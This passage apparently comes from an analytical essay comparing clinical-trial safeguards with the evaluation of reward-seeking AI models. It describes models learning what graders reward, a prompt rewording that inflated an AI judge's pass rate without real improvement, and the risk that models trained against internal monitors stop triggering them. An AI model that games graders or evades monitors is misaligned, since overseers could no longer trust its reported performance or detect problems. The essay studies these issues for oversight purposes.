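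The medical comparison looks stronger if the policy is compared to the company together with its drug, rather than to the drug alone. Companies know what regulators reward, and they respond to it. Merck's way of filling in missing data and Sarepta's emphasis on the age group that did best were not necessarily dishonest, but both companies had a strong reason to prefer the analysis that helped them. Prespecification exists to restrain people who understand the endpoint and have a stake in it, so it is still relevant when a model represents its grader.

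However, a tablet's effects do not depend on what the company hoped the trial would show, whereas what a reward-seeking model has learned about graders is part of the product that people use. Investigators can also question a company's staff and read its internal records. The nearest equivalent for a model is its written reasoning, and Google's accident shows how easily training can spoil it.

Unlike medical researchers, who cannot return patients to an earlier state, developers can easily repeat an experiment from the same starting point. Højmark and colleagues retrained four saved versions of o3 a total of 144 times, changing only the documents. Developers can also reverse a bad change, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, although this does not undo any harm already done to users.

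Some changes can also be inspected. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge rewarded, without making the system more precise at identifying defects. Anyone could read the revised prompt and restore the old one, though reading a prompt does not always reveal what it will do.

Changes to a model's parameters are much harder to read, but researchers have made some progress. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This direct evidence that the representation affected behaviour has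 no equivalent in drug trials.

These advantages have limits. Retraining a saved version takes little compute, but the o3 run that produced the four versions happened only once, and repeating it would take far more. Restoring an old version helps only after someone has noticed a problem. Internal monitors may also stop working if developers train models to avoid setting them off, and that failure could be harder to notice than missing words in written reasoning.
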